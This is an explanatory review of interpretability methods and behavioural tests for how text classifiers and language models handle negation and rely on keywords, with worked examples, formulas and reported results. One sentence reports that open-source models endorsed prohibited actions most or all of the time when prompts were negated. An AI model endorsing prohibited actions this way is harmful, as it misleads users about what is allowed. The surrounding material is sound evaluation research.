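The developer can't tell from this number that the counting classifier will label a film described as "not bad" negative. The ignoring classifier's flaw is easier to catch, because "not" scores 0 and the label is wrong.

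One way to separate the reversing classifier from the counting one is to try "not bad", where "not" scores 3 for the former and −3 for the latter. The other way needs only "not good". It measures the interaction between the two words:

interaction(i, j) = f(both) − f(i alone) − f(j alone) + f(neither)

For the reversing classifier, this is −1 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −3. For the counting classifier, it is −1 − (−3) − 2 + 0 = 0, because that classifier adds the two words' contributions. The last term corrects for the logit of the empty text. If the reversing classifier had a bias that raised every logit by 0.5, leaving out that term would give −3.5 instead of −3.

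| Score | Reversing | Counting | Ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, "not" in "not good" | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Occlusion, "good" in "not good" | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Occlusion, "not" in "not bad" | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Interaction in "not good" | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction in "not bad" | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The occlusion score of "good" also differs between the reversing and counting classifiers, because removing "good" leaves "not" by itself. But a developer could easily misread the reversing classifier's score of −1 as a sign that it treats "good" as a negative word. The interaction alone cannot distinguish the counting classifier from the ignoring one, because it is 0 for both. Identifying all three classifiers from a single phrase requires both the interaction and the score of "not".

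### Interactions that have nothing to do with negation

A nonzero interaction does not prove that a classifier handles negation. One alternative cause is the scale. On the probability scale, the counting classifier gives "not bad" 0.007, "not" 0.047, "bad" 0.119 and the empty text 0.5. The interaction is then

0.007 − 0.047 − 0.119 + 0.5 = 0.34

This effect comes only from the saturation of the sigmoid and disappears on the logit scale, although it looks as if the classifier has learned to treat "not bad" as praise.

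The same thing can happen inside the network, where changing the scale doesn't help. If the counting classifier's logit cannot fall below −3, "not bad" has a logit of −3 instead of −5, and the interaction becomes −3 + 3 + 2 = 2. This is positive although the classifier still counts "not" as a negative word. Similarly, the review with "great" and "superb" had an interaction of 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3 because the two words duplicated each other, and "not good" had the same interaction for the reversing classifier. A developer therefore has to check the label as well. If the classifier labels "not bad" positive and "bad" negative, saturation alone cannot explain the change.

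### Anchors: rules instead of scores

Ribeiro and colleagues addressed the LIME example with Anchors, the rule-based method that Lopardo and Garreau later compared with LIME. For "This movie is not bad.", the anchor was the pair "not" and "bad". A rule's precision, the share of matching texts that keep the label, must reach 95%. In their comparison, Lopardo and Garreau altered texts by removing some words. The 2018 version of Anchors instead replaces words with random ones of the same part of speech, preferring those with similar embeddings, so the text keeps its length and stays readable.

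Trying every set of words would take too long, so the search builds rules one word at a time. At each stage, it estimates the precision of the extended rules from samples, using most of its runs on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, and keeps the ten best. Among the rules that pass the threshold, it returns the one with the highest coverage, the share of altered texts to which the rule applies. Each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

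Anchors can separate the three classifiers using "not good" alone. For the reversing classifier, the anchor must include both words, because the label would change if "bad" replaced "good". For the counting classifier, "not" is enough, since its −3 outweighs even "good". For the ignoring classifier, "good" is enough. The three anchors differ only if the substitutes for "good" include words of criticism. If nearly all of them were other words of praise, "not" alone would pass the threshold for the reversing classifier too.

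The main advantage of a rule is that people can see when it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's answers on new examples or say they didn't know. On one set of questions about a picture, 93% of the students' predictions were right after they saw an anchor, compared with 57.5% after a LIME explanation and 61.5% with no explanation. Students made predictions for only 32% of the questions with an anchor, compared with 72% with LIME, so they gained accuracy by not predicting where the rule didn't apply. None of the study's tasks involved sentiment. Anchors also don't show how strongly each word matters, and for a prediction near the boundary between two labels, the rule can grow so long that it fits hardly any other text.

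### Contextual decomposition of an LSTM

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, measured negation using the internal state of an LSTM. Their method, contextual decomposition, computes how much a chosen phrase by itself contributes to the prediction. At each step, it splits the network's running summary into β, which comes from the phrase alone, and γ, which contains everything that involves other words.

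The split is possible because an LSTM combines words mainly by multiplying signals with gates. Suppose a gate a₁ + a₂ multiplies a signal b₁ + b₂, where a₁ and b₁ come from the phrase and a₂ and b₂ from the rest of the text. The product is

(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂

The term a₁b₁ belongs to β. The other three go to γ, including the two mixed terms, which are interactions between the phrase and its context. The gates also pass sums through curved functions such as tanh, and there the method divides the output among the parts as Shapley values would. With two parts, the share of y₁ in tanh(y₁ + y₂) is

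½ [tanh(y₁) + tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

For y₁ = 2 and y₂ = 1, the shares are 0.60 and 0.40, which before rounding add up to tanh(3) ≈ 0.995. There are never more than four parts, so averaging over all orders takes little compute. After the last word, the output layer turns β into the phrase's score.

Murdoch and colleagues isolated the effect of negation by subtracting the separate scores of the negation word and the negated phrase from the score of the two together. They applied this to an LSTM with 87.2% accuracy on the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which also has labels for the phrases within each sentence. They collected short phrases from the training set with one of 11 negation words, including "not", "never" and "lacks". Some phrases, such as "isn't a bad film", negated criticism, and others, such as "isn't very interesting", negated praise.

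The interaction scores of the two groups were clearly separate and lay at the outer edges of the range for all short phrases. Interactions computed by occlusion overlapped around zero, so occlusion missed many of the negations. Murdoch and colleagues conclude that the LSTM had learned a mechanism for negation. The opposite signs of the two groups' scores support this conclusion, because a classifier that only added up the contributions of individual words would produce interactions near zero for both groups. But the phrases came from the training set, so the experiment doesn't show how well the mechanism works on new combinations of words.

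Contextual decomposition also scores single words differently from older methods. In "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review, it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion all rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues count this as a failure of those methods, but the −1 for "good" in the reversing classifier suggests that such ratings may be reasonable. Occlusion measures what a word adds in its context, while contextual decomposition measures what a phrase contributes without its context. In this context, "favorite" may make the phrase more negative.

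Another of their tests used reviews in which a third to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. It measured how well each method's scores separated the positive parts from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient × input 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. People had labelled the phrases, so this result also depends partly on whether the LSTM classified them the same way.

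The split between β and γ is an approximation, and *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that it can misjudge how much credit belongs to the phrase and how much to its interactions. The method also depends on the network's structure, and Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, saw no straightforward way to apply it to networks with attention, such as BERT and GPT-type models.

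### Pairwise scores for other networks

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, extended the Shapley value from words to pairs of words. Their method needs only a classifier's outputs. In its pairwise form, each word's own score is the logit of that word alone minus the logit of the empty text. For a pair, the method adds the words of the text in random order and computes the interaction in the presence of all words that came before both members of the pair. The average over all orders is

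score(i, j) = (2/n) Σ interaction(i, j given T) / C(n − 1, |T|)

where n is the number of words, T runs over all sets of the other words, and C(n − 1, |T|) is a binomial coefficient. The scores of all words and pairs add up to the logit of the full text minus that of the empty text. For "not good", the reversing classifier gets 0 for "not", 2 for "good" and −3 for the pair. The counting classifier gets −3, 2 and 0, and the ignoring classifier 0, 2 and 0. One set of scores therefore distinguishes all three.

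Dhamdhere and colleagues tried the method on a convolutional network, an older type that detects short patterns of words, and looked for large interactions in a hundred film-review sentences. In a sentence saying that whodunit fans "won't be disappointed", the interaction that captured the negation made up 0.778 of the total change in the output. They argue that a sentiment network without such interactions needs fixing. Some other interactions had no basis in grammar. The opening words "A crisp" had an interaction of 0.48, although "A" had almost no effect by itself, so an ordinary word score for "A" would not have explained why it mattered. They explain that the network gave "crisp" more weight at the beginning of a review.

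As with Shapley values, an exact calculation takes too much computation for long texts. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients to choose a few influential words and studied only the interactions among those. This selection can miss interactions, because a word whose effects cancel out can score near zero and be left out.

Integrated Hessians, the method that Janizek and colleagues propose, uses gradients instead of removing words. It applies integrated gradients twice: once to score word i, and again to find out how much word j contributed to that score. If each word has a single input value x and a baseline b, the result for two different words is

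Γ(i, j) = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ H_ij dα dβ

where H_ij is the second derivative of the output with respect to the two words, at the point b + αβ(x − b). The result is the same for (i, j) and (j, i), and the contribution of the pair is the sum of the two.

A smooth version of the reversing classifier shows how the choice of method affects the scores. Let u and v be the amounts of "not" and "good", from 0 to 1, and let the logit be 2v − 3uv. This agrees with the earlier table at every corner: 0 for "not", 2 for "good" and −1 for both. With a zero baseline, the scores are as follows:

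| Part of "not good" | Shapley value | Shapley–Taylor | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −1.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| "good" | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| The pair | none | −3 | −1.5 |
| Sum | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Integrated Hessians assigns only half of the −3 to the pair and divides the rest between the two words. So it gives "not" a negative score of its own, even though "not" alone leaves the logit at 0. The signs of its scores are still useful, but a developer can't use a single word's score to determine what the classifier would do with that word alone.

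Janizek and colleagues compared two classifiers on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT labelled the sentence positive with a probability of 0.982, and "not" and "bad" interacted positively. A convolutional network labelled it negative with a probability of 0.976, and its main interactions were negative, such as those of "movie" with "not" and with "bad". This fits DistilBERT's higher accuracy, about 0.91 compared with 0.82 for the convolutional network, but the comparison rests on one sentence. Their other examples show that positive interactions can have different causes. "Painfully" and "funny" interacted positively because together they are praise. Several negative adjectives for the same film also did so, because each additional one made less difference to the prediction.

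Many networks use the ReLU function, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so calculating interactions directly from second derivatives would find none. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth curve when computing the scores, without retraining the network. Their method was slower than the alternatives for inputs with few features but faster for inputs with many. They estimated that even a sampling approximation of an older Shapley-based index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs of 500 features each.

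### Interactions in long reviews

A review of 1,000 words has almost 500,000 pairs of words and 166 million groups of three. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that earlier methods that measured interactions by removing words could handle only about 20 features. In their example, "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, although each word is usually negative. SPEX finds that the two words act as a pair.

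SPEX writes the classifier's output as a sum over groups of words:

f(m) = Σ (−1)^(m·k) F(k)

Here m is a list of ones and zeros showing which words remain, and k marks the members of a group. m·k counts how many members remain, and F(k) is the group's coefficient. For the reversing classifier on "not good", the pair's coefficient is −0.75, a quarter of the interaction. A 1,000-word review has 2^1000 possible groups, but SPEX assumes that only a few have large coefficients and that these groups are small.

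SPEX searches for those groups using ideas from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal. It chooses which words to mask so that each large coefficient produces its own pattern of sign changes across the runs. A decoder then uses the pattern to identify the words in the group, so SPEX never has to list all the pairs or triples.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on DistilBERT with film reviews, mostly from IMDB. For each review, they masked 10,000 new random sets of words and checked how well each explanation predicted the classifier's output. SPEX matched the best interaction methods on short texts. On long texts, where those methods could not run, it was clearly more accurate than LIME, Shapley values and other single-word methods. Across their three datasets, the improvement was up to about 20%. SPEX fails if a model depends on many interactions,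 and even a successful run can leave the developer with a long list of word groups to interpret.

It also needs about 20,000 runs for a text with 100 features, according to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in *ProxySPEX*. Their method, also called ProxySPEX, produces equally accurate explanations with about a tenth as many. It relies on a pattern they found in the outputs of language models. When a group of words had a large coefficient, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one word from it did too. For example, if "never", "fails" and "impress" act together, "never" and "fails" probably also have an effect as a pair. Decision trees, which split on one feature after another, are good at learning such patterns. ProxySPEX masks random words, trains a set of small trees to predict the classifier's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees.

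On film reviews of 256 to 512 words, Butler and colleagues ran DistilBERT between roughly 4,000 and 37,000 times per review. The explanations predicted DistilBERT's outputs better than a linear model without interactions, which stopped improving as the number of runs grew. Because DistilBERT is so small, ProxySPEX was only about three times as fast as SPEX. Neither the SPEX paper nor the ProxySPEX paper reports how often its method finds negations. The accuracy tests also mask random words in the reviews, which often removes the word a negation applies to.

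### CheckList and SynthEval

A developer can also test negation directly by writing sentences with known labels. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool that generates such sentences from templates. One template combines a negation ("didn't", "can't say I"), a positive verb ("love", "like") and a thing ("food", "flight"). Google's sentiment service misclassified 76.4% of the sentences from this template.

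Ribeiro and colleagues tested services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on SST-2. The table gives the percentage of sentences on which each failed.

| Test and example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negated neutral word: "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
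| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated praise with neutral text in between: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

In the tests of negated criticism, a neutral label also counted as correct. Vocabulary did not cause the failures. On short sentences with a plainly positive or negative adjective and no negation, failure rates ranged from 0% for BERT to 15% for Google. BERT and RoBERTa had reached 92.7% and 94.8% accuracy on SST-2, so their scores on this standard benchmark showed little sign of the problem.

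BERT's and RoBERTa's results in the neutral-word row are almost no use for judging how they handle "not". SST-2 has no neutral label, and the two models failed on 94.6% and 81.8% of neutral sentences, respectively, even without a negation. The commercial services had a neutral label and failed on fewer than 8% of neutral sentences without a negation. Adding "not" made a real difference to their results, as it would for a counting classifier.

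The services failed the test in the last row almost every time, which suggests a different fault. A counting classifier would pass it, because "wouldn't" would outweigh "great" wherever it stood in the sentence. With the negation this far from "great", the services behaved more like the ignoring classifier. One system can evidently handle "not poor", react wrongly to "not private" and miss a negation several words away. An interaction score for a single phrase could not have revealed all three behaviours.

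*SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses a language model to find sentences worth testing. Llama 2 generated 100,000 sentences and classified their sentiment. People then examined the 10,000 on which its probabilities differed most from those of the classifier under test, and turned recurring errors into templates. Zhao and colleagues tested a DistilBERT model trained on SST-2 and a large RoBERTa model trained on 15 sentiment datasets, both of which were more than 90% accurate on SST-2. The next table shows accuracy, not failure rates, and uses "awful" and "nice" to stand for many negative and positive adjectives.

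| Template | DistilBERT, awful | DistilBERT, nice | RoBERTa, awful | RoBERTa, nice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This book is not … | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| I don't think this book is … | 46.9 | 99.4 | 70.5 | 100.0 |
| I can't find anything … to say about this book | 6.0 | 88.7 | 91.5 | 99.2 |
| It isn't true that this book isn't … | 35.1 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 76.9 |

Both models were almost perfect when "not" came directly before the adjective. When the negation was further away, DistilBERT was usually right about negated praise and usually wrong about negated criticism. A classifier that ignores negation would have failed on both, so this is the pattern of a counting classifier. Double negatives produced a different pattern. DistilBERT labelled every "isn't true that … isn't nice" sentence negative and most of those with "awful" positive, as if the input were only "isn't nice" or "isn't awful".

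Some reversals contain no negation word. When a remark such as "I was wrong" followed a sentence calling a book awful, DistilBERT's accuracy was 2.8% and RoBERTa's was 10.2%. A developer who checked only the interactions of "not" and "never" would have missed these errors.

CheckList and SynthEval show that certain faults exist, but not how common they are in real reviews, because people designed the templates to expose errors and, in SynthEval, started from sentences on which two models had already disagreed. The results come from services as they were in 2019 and 2020 and from models much smaller than current language models, so they do not show how today's language models would label the same sentences.

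### Negation inside current language models

Recent tests of negation mostly use tasks other than sentiment, including all the tests that *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reviews. In one of these, Truong and others (2023) found that larger language models were sometimes less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, although training on instructions reduced the problem. In another, Elkins and Chun (2026) found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under a simple negation and 100% under a compound one.

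*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark of factual, logical and visual questions, each asked with and without a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" After answering the original question correctly, the eight models gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated their answer more often when they had been more confident in the original answer.

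These rates probably overstate the problem for reviews. People seldom ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model may treat the question as a mistake, although Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous. But "not good" is common in the text that language models learn from.

In May 2026, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues reported in *How Language Models Process Negation* that models can process a negation correctly and still give the wrong answer. They tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of factual prompts, one with a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and one without, and compared the logits of a correct and an incorrect answer. Accuracy was 92% to 97% without the negation and 45% to 58% with it, where guessing would give 50%. Yet in 95% to 98% of the pairs, adding the negation moved the logit difference towards the correct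 answer.

This second measure is closely related to occlusion. Suppose the logit of "bird" is 4 higher than that of "dog" after "An animal that can fly is a" and 1 higher after "An animal that cannot fly is a". The negation lowers the difference by 3, so its word score has the right sign, but the model still answers "bird". A score with the right sign therefore doesn't show that the negation's effect is large enough to change the answer.

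Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which favoured words that often occur together, such as "fly" and "bird". They call the components responsible for this "shortcut attention heads". When they let the last token in those layers attend only to itself and the first token, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts, so the gain on new prompts could be smaller. Many errors remained, so late attention cannot be the whole explanation.

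The two studies disagree about how models process negation when they succeed. Zhou and colleagues found that the middle layers mostly build a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid", and suppress the original concept to a lesser extent. According to Yoon and colleagues, models mainly suppress the original answer and promote a default alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris" in place of "Madrid". If the original answer was confident, it can survive because the suppression is too weak. Both groups examined 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but their prompts differed.

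When a sentiment classifier has only two labels, lowering "positive" relative to "negative" is the same as raising "negative", so there is only one alternative label. The model could still make errors if "not" lowered "positive" too little. It would then be more likely to mislabel "not superb" than "not good", because the stronger word would be harder to overcome.

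## Reliance on keywords

Some classifiers react to a single word almost regardless of the text around it. Papers on word scores repeatedly cite four examples of this, but word scores exposed only one of them, the newsgroup classifier. Gradients helped to expose the use of ratings in film reviews, and researchers found the other two cases by counting words and testing classifiers on chosen inputs.

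| Keywords | Label they point to | Classifier | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header words such as "Posting" | atheism | support vector machine | LIME scores |
| Ratings such as "7/10" | positive or negative review | RoBERTa | automatic edits guided by gradients |
| Negation words such as "never" | contradiction | several NLI networks | word counts and classifiers that saw only the hypothesis |
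| Identity words such as "gay" | toxic comment | convolutional network | odd predictions, word counts and sentence templates |

### Header words in a newsgroup classifier

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It labelled 94.0% of held-out posts correctly. But when they explained one of its predictions with LIME, the high-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting", which comes from the message header, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

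*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes the same fault in a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. For one post, the forest gave atheism a probability of 0.58 and LIME gave the word "Posting" a score of 0.15. LIME's linear model therefore estimates that removing the word should lower the probability to about 0.43, but only running the forest on the post without it would confirm this.

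Ribeiro and colleagues removed many words that would not generalise from the training data, retrained the classifier, and tested both versions on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects. Accuracy on the web pages rose from 57.3% to 69.0%, while accuracy on the original test posts fell from 94.0% to 88.6%. They did not report the effect of changing "Posting" alone, so the gain on the web pages can only be attributed to the removed words as a group. Even without headers, the classifier learned to use the names of people who posted often.

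### Ratings in film reviews

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) presents a method that searches for the smallest rewrite of a text that changes a classifier's label. MiCE masks the words with the largest gradient norms and has T5, a Google model that can fill in gaps, write replacements that suit the opposite label. It tries different amounts of masking, up to 55% of the text, and stops when the label flips.

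The classifier was a RoBERTa model with 95.9% accuracy on IMDB. MiCE flipped its label on all 5,000 sampled test reviews, changing 17.3% of the words on average. One review praised the acting, the characters and the story and ended with "7/10". Changing the rating to "4/10" was enough to make the label negative.

To check whether this was specific to one review, Ross and colleagues took the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. For each word, they divided its share of all removals by its share of the original text, and did the same for insertions. In edits that turned a review negative, the tokens removed most disproportionately were "10/10", "8/10", "7/10" and "9". In edits that turned a review positive, the top removed token was "4/10". The evidence that RoBERTa used the ratings is that the edits changed its label, since the gradients only helped to decide where to edit.

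It is debatable whether relying on a written rating such as "4/10" counts as a shortcut. The IMDB dataset takes its labels from the reviewers' own star ratings, with 7 or more out of ten counted as positive and 4 or fewer as negative. Within the dataset, a written rating is therefore nearly perfect evidence, and a review whose author gave the film 4/10 is labelled negative whatever the text says. Relying on the number fails when it is someone else's rating, as in "my brother gave it 4/10, but I loved it".

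### Negation words in natural language inference

For the NLI datasets SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis that followed from it, one that might be true, and one that contradicted it. Adding a negation is a quick way to write a contradiction. For example, given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

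Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise nobody can properly do the task, yet it chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI pairs and about 53% of MNLI pairs. Always guessing the most common label would have been right about 35% of the time. To find the words responsible, they used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance:

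PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word, label) / (P(word) · P(label)) ]

"Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. In SNLI, "cat" was too, probably because many premises described pictures of dogs. However, no single word explains the result, since none of the five strongest contradiction words in either dataset appeared in more than 8% of the contradictions.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a bidirectional LSTM. The model was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of them, with the widest gap on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%). On the other four, it only matched that baseline.

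These results concern the data, so they don't show whether a classifier that also sees the premise uses the same clues. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI networks scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such networks rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But the hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons, and neither team changed a negation word to see what the network would do. This caution is needed because *UNMASK* found that a classifier may not use a word that correlates with the label.

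Errors on particular groups of pairs are more consistent with reliance on keywords. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that standard models tend to do worst on neutral MNLI pairs containing negation words, where a rule that negation means contradiction would give the wrong answer. The training data contains few counterexamples to that rule, with only 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs combining a negation word with entailment.

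### Identity words in comments

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that early toxicity classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave unreasonably high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Word counts suggested an explanation, since "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of comments are toxic, as in the paper's test data, then well over half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. "Queer" and "homosexual" were also heavily over-represented in toxic comments, but "atheist" and "feminist" were not.

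They then varied the word directly. Templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …", filled with different identity words, gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. A classifier that ignores the identity word should raise equally many false alarms for each one, so they added up the differences:

Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|

FPR is the share of all harmless sentences that the classifier labels toxic, and FPR(t) is the same share among harmless sentences that contain the identity word t.

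Another measure is the chance that a random toxic sentence gets a higher score than a random harmless one, which was 0.952 on the templates. When Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the affected words to the training data, it rose to 0.960, while adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946. The improvement is small, but the comparison supports their explanation that the classifier had seen too few harmless uses of these words. They found the problem without using word scores, though other researchers later penalised high word scores on identity words during training.

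### From single texts to a list of suspect words

A developer who wants to find such words with attribution has to get from scores for single texts to a ranking of the vocabulary. Ribeiro and colleagues did this by combining the size of a word's LIME scores over many texts:

I(j) = √( Σ |W(i, j)| )

W(i, j) is the score of word j in text i. The method ranks words using the absolute values of these scores, so the ranking doesn't show which label a word supports. It then chooses a few texts for a person to read, so that their explanations together contain as many of the important words as possible.

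The ranking of words also depends on how their scores are averaged across texts. If a word counts as 0 in texts where it is absent, commas and full stops rank highest, as they did in the Stanford course notebook. If the average covers only the texts that contain the word, a rare word can rank first because of one accidental high score.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, built a procedure with a correction for rare words and two further filters:

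1. Take the attention that BERT's classification token pays to each word in the last layer, multiply it by the probability of the predicted label, and give it a minus sign if that label is negative. Average the results for each word t over the dataset to get ā(t), then compute log(ā(t) / Σ ā) − λ / log(1 + c(t)), where c(t) is the number of times the word occurs.
2. Apply the same classifier to a second dataset, rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and keep the words that matter much more in one dataset than in the other. "Great" should matter everywhere, "Spielberg" only in film reviews.
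3. Replace each remaining word with synonyms and keep those for which accuracy changes. This is meant to rescue words such as "delicious", which are relevant but only in restaurant reviews.

In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the label from negative to positive. In another, replacing "iPhone" with "ipod" changed it from positive to negative.

Three crowd workers judged each candidate word by whether it determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 words that the workers considered shortcuts.

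| Reviews | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Yelp | 18 | 30 | 56 |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78 | 100 | 100 |

On film and restaurant reviews, the raw importance scores alone were nearly useless for finding shortcuts, because most words that influence a sentiment classifier should influence it. The filters helped, but two thirds of the words on the final SST-2 list were still not shortcuts. Using integrated gradients instead of attention made little difference, with shortcuts making up 34% of the SST-2 list and 60% of the Yelp list.

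The crowd workers could judge whether a word was relevant to the sentiment, but not whether BERT had used it, so the percentages do not measure faithfulness. A stronger test used biographies of surgeons and physicians, selected so that gender predicted the occupation. Six of the ten highest-ranked words were gendered, including "mrs." and "she".

The procedure has three weaknesses. The logarithm in step 1 is undefined for negative numbers, so as printed the formula can rank only words associated with one of the two labels, and the top words listed for SST-2 and Yelp are nearly all praise. The ranking also depends on λ, the strength of the penalty for rare words. Wang and colleagues consider the effect small, but raising λ from 4 to 10 replaced 44% of the top 50 words. Finally, step 2 will miss any shortcut that works in both datasets. It could easily treat ratings such as "7/10" as legitimate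 evidence if restaurant customers and film viewers both write them.

Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, looked for shortcuts without human judges. They used a form of input reduction that ranked the words once by integrated gradients and masked them instead of deleting them. The words still unmasked just before the label changed formed a pattern, such as "never" → contradiction. They extracted patterns from 1,000 texts at a time and checked each on a second dataset where it occurred at least 100 times.

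A pattern counted as a shortcut if it met three conditions:

- On the original data, more than 70% of the predictions that followed the pattern were right.
- On the second dataset, the classifier gave the pattern's label to more than half of the texts containing its words.
- Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms and misses, was more than 5 points lower on those texts than on the second dataset as a whole.

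The classifiers were RoBERTa models trained on MNLI and on tweet sentiment. The second datasets were ANLI, a deliberately difficult NLI dataset, and Amazon reviews.

| Word | Label | Texts given that label (%) | Difference in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | contradiction | 80.3 | −9.0 |
| not | contradiction | 55.0 | −55.6 |
| soon | neutral | 64.1 | −6.5 |
| worst | negative | 97.5 | −25.4 |
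| Excellent | positive | 96.2 | −7.2 |

The search recovered the negation words without anyone naming them beforehand, and it found "soon", which Haraguchi and colleagues describe as previously unknown. The percentages alone don't prove that the classifier relies on a keyword. Most Amazon reviews containing "Excellent" are probably positive, so a classifier that read every word properly would also label most of them positive. The difference in F1 is better evidence because it shows that the classifier makes more mistakes when the word is present, but those texts may also be harder for other reasons. Replacing the word would show whether it causes the mistakes.

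### Is "excellent" a shortcut?

Haraguchi and colleagues list "excellent" as a shortcut. Wang and colleagues found it among the most important words in Yelp reviews in the first step of their procedure, but their printed list of confirmed shortcuts, which includes words such as "patio" and "burgers", omits it. MiCE over-inserted "excellent" more than any other word when editing negative reviews to make them positive. This shows that RoBERTa responds to the word, but not that it is wrong to do so.

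Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Their example is "amazing", which can occur in a negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentence. A competent reader works out the sentiment from how the words combine, so a dataset that tests understanding should make every label equally likely given any one word. Otherwise, a model can get the right answer without the skill the dataset is supposed to test.

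They also explain why real data never look like this. Suppose positive and negative texts with a certain word are equally common, but the people who collect the data discard a share r of the negative ones. For every positive text, 1 − r negative ones remain, so

P(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, the probability is 0.67. Collecting more data in the same way will not bring the probability back to 0.5 but will make the imbalance easier to detect.

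Their test asks whether a word's link with a label is stronger than chance would produce:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and p₀ is the share expected without a correlation, which is 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for NLI. Among thousands of words, some will pass an ordinary threshold by chance, so Gardner and colleagues divide the significance level of 0.01 by the number of words tested (the Bonferroni correction). For the 28,000 words of SNLI, z must exceed about 5.

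For the actor whose name appears in 100 reviews, 90 of them positive, z is 0.4 / 0.05 = 8. If "excellent" appears in 2,000 reviews, 80% of them positive, its z is about 27, so the test gives far stronger evidence against it than against the actor's name.

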